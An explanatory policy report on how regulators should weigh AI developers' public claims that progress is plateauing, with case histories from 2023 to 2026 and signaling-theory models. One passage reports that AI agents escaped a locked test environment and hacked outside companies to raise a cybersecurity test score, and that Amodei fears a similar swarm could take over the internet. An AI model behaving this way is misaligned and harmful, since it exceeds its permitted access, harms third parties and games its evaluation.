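# How regulators should interpret AI developers' public claims about capability plateaus

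## What is a plateau claim, and what depends on it?

A plateau claim is a public statement by an AI developer that the capability of AI systems, or the gains from some method of improving them, has stopped rising or is rising more slowly. These claims matter to governments because officials base AI rules partly on guesses about what the next systems will be able to do, and developers know far more about that than officials do. Developers also have a stake in whether progress is slowing, since it affects their funding and the rules they will have to follow.

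An early case came in April 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told an audience at MIT that AI had reached "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models" (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*). The European Parliament was then drafting its version of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The drafters had already postponed a committee vote set for April 26 because of ChatGPT, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. In the week after Altman's remark, a group of Members of the European Parliament (2023) published an open letter promising rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", the large general-purpose models that other products run on.

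A legislator who wrongly took Altman to mean that AI was near its ceiling would have had a reason to drop those rules. Altman expected capability to keep rising quickly, through models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) or through several small models working together. He was right about size, at least for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* put GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, at perhaps an eighth of GPT-4's size, though the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

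### How models improve

Developers build a language model in stages, and they can look for gains at each one. In pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems or tasks, and the training process rewards successful answers or actions. After training ends, developers can still get better answers through inference scaling, which lets the model use more computation on each question to try several approaches and catch some of its own mistakes. OpenAI's o1 model brought this method to prominence in 2024. Better algorithms help throughout because they get the same result from less computation or data.

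The methods also reinforce one another. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes how a model that thinks for longer reaches more correct answers, which then make the next round of reinforcement learning easier. The essay compares the situation after o1 to the car industry about fifteen years earlier, when combustion engines were getting cleaner only slowly and the first hybrids and electric cars were coming to market.

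Gains from one source can shrink while total gains do not. Suppose that in one year pre-training adds six points to the best model's score on some index and reinforcement learning adds two. The next year, pre-training adds three and reinforcement learning adds six. The gain from pre-training has halved, but the total gain has risen from eight points to nine.

Pre-training also has diminishing returns, even when nothing has gone wrong. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past results, that relates the resources used in training to the model's error. A simple version is E = aC^(−b), where E is the error, C is the computation, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about 11 percent, so cutting it by another 11 percent takes ten times as much computation again. A developer could therefore truthfully say that progress was becoming ruinously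 expensive even while the law held exactly.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

The narrowest plateau claim is that returns to one method have fallen. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said this of pre-training in November 2024, amid press reports that several companies' new models had disappointed them. The claim is true if a model that received, say, ten times the resources improved by clearly less than the earlier curve predicted, and false if it improved as much as predicted. If nobody outside the developer knows what resources it used, the claim is unsupported. *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) raised this objection. The big laboratories had not disclosed how much extra data, hardware and electricity went into the new models, so outsiders could not tell whether scaling had failed or had barely been tried. The advocacy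 group added that Sutskever's own start-up could not match the big laboratories' budgets, which gave him an interest in saying that clever ideas mattered more than money. Claims of this kind still appear, and not only from developers. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, described a Stanford study of November 2026 as finding that scaling is hitting limits.

The claim that overall capability is rising more slowly is much broader, because it covers every method of improving AI and includes internal models, which companies use themselves but have not released. It is true if the best systems gain less per month than they used to, on a measure that stays comparable over time. One disappointing product does not establish it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people concluded that AI was approaching its limits. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*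 pointed out that GPT-5 was not a much bigger model, so a large leap was never likely, and that it fell exactly on the exponential trend recorded by METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR's measure also has limits. METR reported the same month that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without tidying it up, so automatic scoring may overstate their abilities.

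Some of the evidence people offer for a general slowdown is about the gap between companies, not the pace of progress. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that weekend that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His reasons, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), were that the leading models clustered around similar benchmark scores and that companies kept overtaking one another. This is decent evidence against the scenario he had in mind, in which one company's model improves itself and leaves the rest behind. It isn't evidence of a slowdown, because five companies can all improve quickly and still have similar scores. Sacks himself went on to acknowledge strong improvement.

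A paradigm-shift claim is that one method of improvement is running out and another is taking its place. Altman's 2023 remark was roughly of this kind. Either part of the claim can be wrong. The old method may still supply most of the gains, or the new one may work only where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and then stall. One test is how a company divides its spending between the two methods. As CFG notes, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, could soon use more computation than pre-training. A company's own accounts would show whether it had. A regulator who believes a paradigm-shift claim should probably watch more closely afterward, since a new method makes the pace of progress harder to forecast and companies guard the details.

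The claim that a model is below a capability threshold concerns one model at one time. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give expert-level help with a biological weapon, at which a law or a company's own policy requires further safeguards. The claim is true if the model cannot reach that level even when skilled testers try hard to draw out its full ability, which is known as elicitation, and false if anyone can get it there with better prompts, extra tools or more computation. A brief test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence for the claim. The claim also does not describe the rate of progress, since a model can be well below the threshold while its successor, already in training, is above it.

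Finally, a company may say that it is slowing down by choice, as Amodei called for in September 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* reports him describing the speed of progress as a "warning sign", and White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that other major developers backed him. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports Altman saying that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing is not stopping. Such a claim is true if the company could train stronger systems sooner but holds back, which should show up as postponed training runs or as chips moved to other work. It is false if the work carries on as before, or if a shortage of chips or money would have forced the delay anyway. Treating such a claim as a plateau claim would be a bad mistake. Amodei wants to slow down because capability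 is rising too fast, and a company that chose to slow down can speed up again.

### Decisions that could turn on a claim

The timing of legislation is the most obvious thing that depends on a plateau claim. ChatGPT's arrival made European legislators redraft their bill, and a convincing report of stagnation could have had the opposite effect. California now faces a similar choice. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on November 18, recommends mandatory safety standards, emergency shutdown powers and the authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A legislator who thought capability had leveled off overall would see little need to hurry. News that only pre-training had slowed should not have the same effect, because the fear behind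 the cap is that AI systems will find new methods themselves.

Training-compute thresholds are even more exposed, because they assume a link between computation and capability. Under the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider can contest this presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, which turns the below-threshold claim into a formal legal argument. California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and explicitly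 includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Neither threshold counts the computation a finished model uses to answer users' questions, so inference scaling can make a model more capable without moving it closer to the threshold.

A claim about returns can be used to argue for raising or lowering these thresholds. Companies can argue for a higher threshold if computation now yields less capability, but the threshold should come down if better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. Both jurisdictions expect to revisit the figures. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes the European threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted later and used alongside capability benchmarks. In California, the Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on the definition of a "frontier model" by January 1, 2027, and new ones every year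 after that, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

A plateau claim could also affect how often developers report on risk. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. A developer that says its internal models have stopped improving could use this to argue for a longer interval. The governor's recommendations would tighten the rules by requiring independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment.

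Staffing is the least visible of these decisions and perhaps the hardest to reverse, because an agency that lets its technical experts go during a lull cannot rehire them as soon as a new method works.

### Two ways of being wrong

If a regulator believes a false plateau claim, it relaxes oversight while progress continues. Rules arrive late, tests are too rare, and the first sign of a dangerous capability may be an accident or an attack. A regulator who rejects a true claim burdens companies with tests and paperwork designed for a danger that has stopped growing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a closely related "evidence dilemma": a government may entrench policies that do not work if it responds too early, but it leaves society exposed if it responds too late.

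An article in City Journal warns against overregulation, drawing on a model from the economist Robin Hanson. In this model, the computing power that different tasks require follows a log-normal distribution: a few tasks need very little, most fall in a broad middle, and a few need an enormous amount. Exponential growth in computing moves through this distribution at a steady rate, so past the middle each further step unlocks fewer tasks. The article argues that AI may already have passed that point, and that the cost of complying with regulation therefore matters more. The model is reasonable, but it doesn't show where the middle is, and progress does not appear to have slowed since the article was published. Ziosi and colleagues, writing in November 2026, describe a year of striking advances in areas from mathematics to coding. Safety rules would still have some use even in a real plateau,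 because existing models can do harm and more people come to depend on them each year.

### Complacency or breathing space

Even if a slowdown is real, observers disagree about whether it is good for regulation. Leicht (2024) makes the pessimistic case in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*. He argues that when few impressive releases make the news, politicians lose interest in AI rules, while industry presses them to cut existing ones to revive progress. People who warned of rapidly growing risks seem to have raised a false alarm, so officials discount their next warning too. Meanwhile, chips keep getting cheaper and more businesses build AI into their work. When a new method arrives, it can use that computing power and spread at once through products people already use, and it may bring risks that the old safeguards do not address.

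The reaction to GPT-5 partly bears him out. Transformer worried that the launch had given people like Sacks "a false sense of security". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the notion of imminent human-level AI "effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* quotes his remark and objects that officials were building policy on such readings. But Sacks belonged to an administration that already favored light regulation, so GPT-5 may have given him an argument without changing his mind. He also allowed that "this could change", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) noted. And talk of a plateau did not stop California from enacting Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, less than two months after the launch.

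Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made the optimistic case in a piece carried by the Taipei Times. She wrote that technologies tend to follow an S-curve, starting slowly, rising steeply and then slowing as they change form. A slowdown in AI, she argued, would give regulators time to design better guardrails. She added that the AI Act still needed sharper definitions of harm, and that the standards bodies working on them would do better without a flood of new models causing unexpected problems.

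Her argument depends on a slowdown across the whole field, but her evidence was mostly about one method. The same column mentions o1 and the search for gains after training, which is where the next progress came from. The Center for AI Policy accepted that a slowdown was possible but was more anxious than she was. It estimated that slower scaling might delay superintelligent machines from 2027 or 2028 to the mid-2030s, and argued that Congress should legislate at once because even that left only a few years to prepare.

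Whether a lull helps therefore depends a good deal on what governments do during it, and Leicht's remedy would also suit Olson's regulators. He wants governments to rely less on forecasts and to give agencies the expertise, access and tools to follow the field themselves. That spending makes sense whether progress is fast or slow, and it would make officials less dependent on developers' claims about its pace.

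## What have developers said about slowing progress, and what happened next?

In their best-known remarks since 2023 about slowing progress, leaders of AI companies said that one way of improving models was reaching its limits, and they usually named another that would replace it. Reporters and officials often took these remarks to mean that AI progress as a whole was slowing.

### Altman on giant models, 2023

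People who repeated Altman's remark at MIT tended to leave out its qualifications. According to The Decoder's *Large language models*, he accepted that parameter counts might keep growing and objected mainly to using them to measure progress. He compared the race for parameters to the chip industry's race for clock speed in the 1990s and 2000s. Today's phone chips are far more powerful than the processors of that time, and hardly anyone asks about their clock speed. If the comparison holds, AI still had plenty of room to improve.

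Outsiders had little to check the remark against. OpenAI had published the size of its earlier models but kept GPT-4's secret, and nobody had confirmed the figure of one trillion parameters that the news site Semafor reported. Altman also had a commercial reason to prefer smaller models. GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million to train, and Meyer relayed the suggestion that cost was behind Altman's thinking. Altman could have said the same thing whether OpenAI had found that making models larger no longer helped or could no longer afford to do it.

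GPT-4o confirmed what Altman had said about the size of OpenAI's main product, but he was wrong if he meant that OpenAI had finished with giant models. By September 2024, the company had completed a first round of training on a massive new model, known internally as Orion.

In 2023, Bill Gates, co-founder of OpenAI's backer Microsoft, made the broader claim to the German newspaper Handelsblatt that this kind of AI had "reached a plateau" (Wilkins, *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*). If he meant the whole field, OpenAI's o1 proved him wrong the following year.

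### Three reports and a round of denials, 2024

The news reports that made "the wall" a common phrase in November 2024 focused on Orion. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the GPT models were improving more slowly and that OpenAI was devising new techniques to compensate. Days later, Reuters published Sutskever's remark that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. He had left OpenAI earlier that year to found a start-up, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) reported that SSI was working on an alternative, which he declined to describe.

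Bloomberg's report, which NDTV ran in India as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, was the most detailed. Two people familiar with Orion said that it had fallen short on coding questions it had not been trained on. It was also a smaller improvement over OpenAI's existing models than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. Google's next Gemini model was below the company's expectations. Anthropic had trained a model called Claude 3.5 Opus that beat its predecessor, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost. The company had also removed the words "coming soon" from some of its web pages, which a spokesperson attributed to marketing.

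Anonymous sources described similar trouble at three competing companies, which makes the story hard to dismiss. It was less clear what had gone wrong. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, listed several reasons a company might hold back a larger model: training had failed for technical reasons, the result was underwhelming, or engineers were still trying to improve it through tuning. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, didn't think the long wait proved much. He noted in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) that GPT-4 had used about 100 times the computation of GPT-3, which came out 33 months earlier. Another increase of that size might require a million chips, more than any known cluster had.

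Developers quickly denied that progress was slowing. Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* reported that Altman posted "There is no wall" on November 14, without elaborating. He was answering Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, who had said that his own predictions of diminishing returns had come true. An Anthropic spokesperson told Booth that the company had seen no "signs of deviations from scaling laws". Both this statement and Bloomberg's seemingly contradictory account of 3.5 Opus could be true, because a model can predict text as well as scaling laws forecast and still do worse than its makers hoped on tests of coding or reasoning.

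Amodei was more careful than his company's spokesperson. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* quotes him as seeing no evidence "that things are leveling off" but adding that progress "could stop at any time". On a podcast he called scaling laws "empirical regularities" that he would bet on without being certain. He also said that the rate of improvement pointed to human-level AI by 2026 or 2027, though hardly anyone else gave a date.

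Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* quoted a speaker at an industry conference that month who reconciled the two camps. The speaker said that training on huge amounts of internet data seemed to have "genuinely hit a wall", "but we haven't hit a wall on progress ...".

The following year mostly supported that view. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the modest name GPT-4.5, and Anthropic never released 3.5 Opus. Meanwhile, reasoning models like o1 improved quickly. By August 2025, an OpenAI model of this type had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* cites this result as evidence against claims of a slowdown.

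This outcome was not obvious in advance. Narayanan and colleagues noted in late 2024 that o1 had brought big gains in mathematics and physics but almost none in English. Reasoning models also made poor agents, which are programs that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. In a test of reproducing published research, the best agent scored 38 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, and 24 percent with o1-mini, a small reasoning model. They thought, correctly, that developers could fix this without much trouble. They also saw signs that reinforcement learning might stall outside narrow domains, as it had a decade earlier after its successes in Atari games, but that concern has proved less accurate.

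### Pichai's steeper hill

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said at a New York Times conference in early December 2024 that progress would get harder, that "the low-hanging fruit is gone" and that the next stage would need deeper breakthroughs. In *Google CEO* (Sauer, 2024), CNBC reported the speech under a headline that AI development was "finally slowing down".

Pichai also said nearly the opposite of the headline of Landymore's article, *Google CEO Says Easy AI Gains Are Over*. Landymore reported that Pichai did not "fully subscribe to the wall notion" and saw no reason why companies couldn't keep scaling up. He was "very confident there will be a lot of progress" in 2025, and expected models to get better at reasoning and at completing sequences of actions. That was a good forecast. Even if each advance takes more effort, a company with a growing budget and more ideas may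 progress just as fast as before.

Two months earlier Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, had told another conference that his company saw "a lot of low-hanging fruit". He and Pichai were probably not disagreeing, because Weil's remark comes up in the Reuters story in a discussion of o1's method, while Pichai was talking about the early days of scaling, when simply adding computation brought quick gains.

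Sutskever returned to the subject about a week after Pichai, at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he expected agents and synthetic data (computer-generated training material) to come next. Unlike Altman in November, he gave a reason for his claim, but he did not say when pre-training would end.

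### GPT-5 and the age of research, 2025

In August 2025 the public inferred a plateau that no leading developer had announced. Sam Altman did admit that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch of GPT-5, but he was referring to a backlash over the model's colder personality, which had forced the company to bring back GPT-4o (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). He also said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers. He would be unlikely to plan this if he thought more computing had stopped producing gains, although announcing it committed him to very little.

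The name GPT-5 probably caused much of the disappointment, because people expected as big a leap as GPT-4 had been. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* quotes a commenter who pointed out that OpenAI had given the name to a cheap, fast model. OpenAI could have used the name four months earlier for o3, a reasoning model, or saved it for the model that won gold in mathematics. The same technical progress would then have looked quite different to outsiders.

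Marcus said he heard few companies describe 2025's models as much more useful than 2024's, even though the newer models scored higher on benchmarks. Wilkins took this as a sign that AI wasn't really getting better. But usefulness also depends on how well businesses adapt their products and habits, so it can lag behind capability for years.

In November 2025 Sutskever described a return to research. According to The Decoder (2025), he said that the "age of scaling" had run from 2020 to 2025 and that the field now needed new ideas about how models could learn more efficiently, as people do. Many took this as another plateau claim. He soon clarified that scaling would keep delivering improvements and progress would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing.

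He had given different dates a year earlier, when he told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling and that the age of discovery had already returned. By his later account, the age of scaling had barely begun when the 2010s ended, and it was still under way when he spoke to Reuters. He may have misspoken in 2024, but a claim that an era has ended is hard to test when the person making it changes the era's dates.

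### Scoring the claims

| Date | Speaker and position | Claim | Kind | What the next year showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | The era of giant models is ending, and other methods will improve them | Paradigm shift | Right about GPT-4o, but OpenAI went on to train Orion |
| November 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of SSI | Results from scaling up pre-training have plateaued | Returns to one method | Plausible, given Orion and 3.5 Opus, but outsiders lacked the data to check |
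| November 2024 | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | "There is no wall" | Denial of an overall slowdown | Right about AI as a whole, too vague to score on pre-training |
| November 2024 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | No evidence of leveling off, though progress could stop at any time | Denial of an overall slowdown | Right |
| December 2024 | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | Progress will get harder, but 2025 will bring a lot of it | Returns to one method, with a denial of an overall slowdown | Right about 2025; "harder" has no agreed measure |
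| December 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of SSI | Pre-training as we know it will end | Paradigm shift | No deadline, so nothing could refute it |
| November 2025 | Ilya Sutskever, founder of SSI | The age of scaling is giving way to an age of research | Paradigm shift | Progress did not stall, as he said; the missing ingredient is still unknown |

These remarks are famous, so how often they proved right is weak evidence about developers in general. Remarks become famous when they make good headlines, so duller and more exact statements get overlooked. The table includes no developer's plateau claim from 2026, though there may well have been some.

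The speakers were fairly accurate, but that was easy because AI kept improving throughout these years. Anyone who always denied a general slowdown would have been right every time. Nobody can tell from this record whether the same executives would have admitted to a real slowdown. Their more specific claims were mostly about pre-training, and the worst errors came from listeners who applied those claims to AI progress as a whole.

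Narayanan and colleagues suggested that someone systematically analyze ten years of predictions by prominent insiders. They expected the predictions to have a poor record, citing the industry's long overoptimism about self-driving cars, and concluded that policymakers should stop deferring to insiders' forecasts. A fair analysis would have to include predictions regardless of how they turned out, and define in advance what would count as success and by when. Most of the remarks in the table are too vague to score this way, and even Amodei's "2026 or 2027" depends on what counts as human-level AI.

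### What officials made of it

In a post that Marginal Revolution reproduces, Sacks drew policy conclusions from the state of AI in August 2025. He wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check the results. He concluded that predictions of mass job loss were as overhyped as predictions of human-level AI. He also wanted more American companies to release open models, and warned that governments could turn "Trust & Safety" work into censorship.

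Others in Washington held views similar to his. *GPT-5*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, described the capital as "rapidly deciding" that AI would not improve much more, and blamed people who cared mainly about American companies' market share. The essay was written in alarm and may have exaggerated how widely this view had spread. Krishnan's dismissal of imminent human-level AI fits the description better than Sacks's post, which praised the progress companies were making.

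Within a year the same administration had changed course. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that this prompted the White House to act as the industry's gatekeeper. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sacks's point about objectives was still literally true, since people had set the score the agents were pursuing, but it was a poor guide to what the agents would do to reach it.

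Plateau claims also mattered for rules that assumed AI models would keep getting larger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and officials put the threshold above every existing model to catch future, larger ones. As Booth explained, American limits on chip exports to China rested on the same expectation. Both policies would be somewhat less effective if computation mattered less. Narayanan and colleagues welcomed the weakening of the thresholds, writing that the end of model scaling would make training-compute thresholds "even harder to defend".

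Scott Singer, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Booth that a few months was probably too short to judge by. "You could hit a plateau and then hit extremely rapid gains," he said. An official whom the reaction to GPT-5 had persuaded that progress had plateaued would have seen much the same thing happen in 2026.

### From walls to brakes, 2026

By mid-2026 the leading developers were worried about the acceleration of AI progress. On June 4 Anthropic became the first of them to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, Axios reported. Anthropic disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international system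 that could slow development. OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and Altman told reporters at the Capitol that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made the fullest case for slowing progress. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. He was also alarmed by OpenAI's runaway agents and feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. In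 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation.

Altman and SpaceX CEO Elon Musk responded favorably. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called such agreement between competitors rare but wrote that other forces were still pushing for speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public.

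Amodei's factual claim also calls for caution, because a company about to go public gains if investors believe its technology is speeding up, and a limit on everyone's pace could help whoever is ahead. But the claim has support from outside Anthropic. Employees of its competitors signed the July petition, and OpenAI had disclosed an embarrassing security failure of its own and paused training because of it.

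Amodei's call to slow down only makes sense if AI is moving quickly, so it isn't a claim about a plateau, however much weight his evidence deserves. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, and he compared the effort to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A successful slowdown wouldn't look like a plateau either, since he wrote that "progress will still seem fast."

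A call to slow down doesn't show that anyone has slowed down. The signatories of the July petition said that competition made it impossible for any one company to slow down alone, and roughly 40 percent of the American stock market was by then tied to hopes for AI. If companies do slow down, regulators will find their public releases harder to interpret. A year with few releases could mean that capability has stopped rising, or that developers are withholding stronger models.

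## When does signaling theory say a claim can be believed?

Signaling theory, which economists have studied since the 1970s, applies to a regulator trying to interpret a quiet year. The sender, here the developer, knows something that the receiver, the regulator, has to act on, and the two want somewhat different things. Whether the regulator should believe the developer depends mostly on how much the developer would lose by lying and whether anyone can check the claim. A chief executive loses almost nothing by giving an interview, but cancelling an order for chips can cost billions of dollars. Test results are hard to fake if an outsider can repeat the tests.

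### Cheap talk

A message is cheap talk if the receiver cannot check it and sending it does not itself leave the sender worse off, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who is applying to a company that has one demanding job and one undemanding one. If she would be unhappy in a job that doesn't match her ability, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the company will learn nothing from her claim.

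Many developers probably fall between these two cases. A developer that wants lighter rules would like the regulator to think progress is a bit slower than it is. But it may not want the regulator to be badly wrong, because a serious accident under weak rules could drive away its customers and lead to much harsher rules. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models communication between parties whose interests partly agree. In the model, the sender deliberately reveals only the range in which the truth lies. The closer the two parties' interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

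Suppose, for example, that the true pace of progress, t, is a number from 0 (stalled) to 1 (as fast as anyone thinks possible), with every value equally likely. The regulator chooses a, the pace it will prepare for, and its loss is (a − t)². The developer's loss is (a − (t − b))², where b is its bias. If b is 0.1, the developer wants the regulator to prepare for a pace 0.1 below the true one. Because the errors are squared, large ones hurt both of them far more than small ones.

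Precise reports can't stay credible here. If the regulator believed them, a developer at 0.8 would report 0.7. A regulator that noticed this would add 0.1 to every figure, the developer would then report 0.6, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the figures.

Two vague words do better. Suppose the developer says "slow" when t is below some cut, c, and "fast" when it is above. A regulator that hears "slow" does best to prepare for the middle of the lower range, c/2. If it hears "fast", it prepares for (1 + c)/2. For the arrangement to last, a developer exactly at the cut must not care which word it uses, so the response it wants, c − b, has to lie halfway between the regulator's two responses:

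c − b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = ¼ + c/2

This gives c = ½ + 2b, or 0.7 when b is 0.1. "Slow" then means anything from 0 to 0.7, and the regulator prepares for 0.35. "Fast" means 0.7 to 1, and the regulator prepares for 0.85.

A developer at 0.75 wants the regulator to prepare for 0.65. If it says "slow", the regulator's response is 0.30 too low for the developer, and if it says "fast", the response is only 0.20 too high. It therefore admits to fast progress, because saying "slow" would lower the response too far. A developer at 0.65 says "slow", although its progress is well above average. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the mirror image, in which the sender wants the receiver to err upward by 0.1. There the cut is 0.3, and the responses are 0.15 and 0.65.

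In the original example, "fast" is more informative than "slow" because the developer says it only when it must. "Fast" narrows the possibilities to a range of 0.3, while "slow" leaves a range of 0.7. The regulator would have prepared for 0.5 before hearing anything, so "fast" moves its estimate by 0.35 and "slow" by only 0.15. When a developer is known to want lighter rules, its plateau claims should therefore change a regulator's estimate only a little, while an admission that progress is fast should change it a lot.

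A third word, such as "moderate", wouldn't help. The same indifference condition makes each range wider than the one above it by 4b, which is 0.4 here, and three such ranges would not fit between 0 and 1. As the bias grows, the range for "fast" shrinks, and it vanishes when b reaches 0.25 and the cut reaches 1. From that point on, every developer says "slow", so the regulator learns nothing from the claim.

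Random errors in communication can let through some information that would otherwise be lost. Blume and colleagues found that with enough noise, communication remains possible up to a bias of 0.5. A regulator that hears "fast" but suspects a garbled message will react less strongly, so admitting fast progress harms the developer less. Press coverage doesn't help in this way, because the headlines about Pichai and Sutskever erred mostly in one direction.

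The bias of 0.1 is made up, and nobody knows the real figure for any company. A developer that wants the lightest possible rules whether or not progress has plateaued is like Sally when she always wants the better-paid job, so its plateau claims are worthless as evidence. In theory, even friendly parties may fail to communicate, because it is always consistent for the receiver to ignore all talk and for the sender, knowing this, to babble. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie. They write that in practice people start with the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

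### Costly signals

A sender whose words aren't believed can do something that would be too costly for a liar. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) applied this idea to workers who want to convince employers of their ability. Education can convince an employer even if it teaches nothing useful. According to *Signaling to Experts*, it only has to be more costly for less productive workers.

To make a claim credible, an action must cost a truthful developer less than being believed is worth, and a lying developer more. Expense alone is not enough, because a liar may gain from paying it too. For example, an advertising campaign about slowing progress would cost a billion dollars whether or not progress was slowing, so a liar would still run it if being believed were worth two billion.

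Cancelling an order for computing capacity looks more promising. Suppose a developer says that AI capability as a whole has leveled off, then cancels a $10 billion order and pays a $3 billion penalty, saving $7 billion. If the claim is true, the capacity would have earned only $7 billion, so cancelling costs nothing on balance. If the claim is false, the capacity would have earned $25 billion, so cancelling costs $18 billion. If cancelling wins the developer lighter rules worth $5 billion to it, it will cancel if its claim is true but not if it is false.

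This signal can easily become unreliable, however. If other companies would pay $22 billion for the capacity, a lying developer would lose only $3 billion by selling it instead of using it, so it would sell to gain $5 billion from lighter rules. A developer might also publicly cancel one contract while renting similar capacity through a partner, or cancel because it has run out of money. The regulator would have to see the company's total computing capacity and know that the company couldn't quickly replace what it gave up.

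How strongly chip purchases count against a plateau claim also depends on which claim the developer made. Chips bought for pre-training can also be used for reinforcement learning or to answer customers' questions, so a developer that truthfully says pre-training has stalled may well keep or enlarge its order. Even a general plateau in capability is compatible with buying more chips if the number of users is growing. Large purchases count against a broad plateau claim without refuting it, and they are very little evidence against a narrow one. Announced purchases are even weaker evidence, since a company can announce them long before it signs the contracts.

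A policy brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies costly signals to AI more broadly. It describes four ways in which a signal can be costly:

- A government or company can tie its hands through a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- It can sink costs at the outset, for instance by building test facilities.
- It can accept costs that fall due in installments, such as keeping account of how a data center uses its chips.
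- It can pay reducible costs, which it may recover later depending on how it behaves. CSET's examples include investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily.

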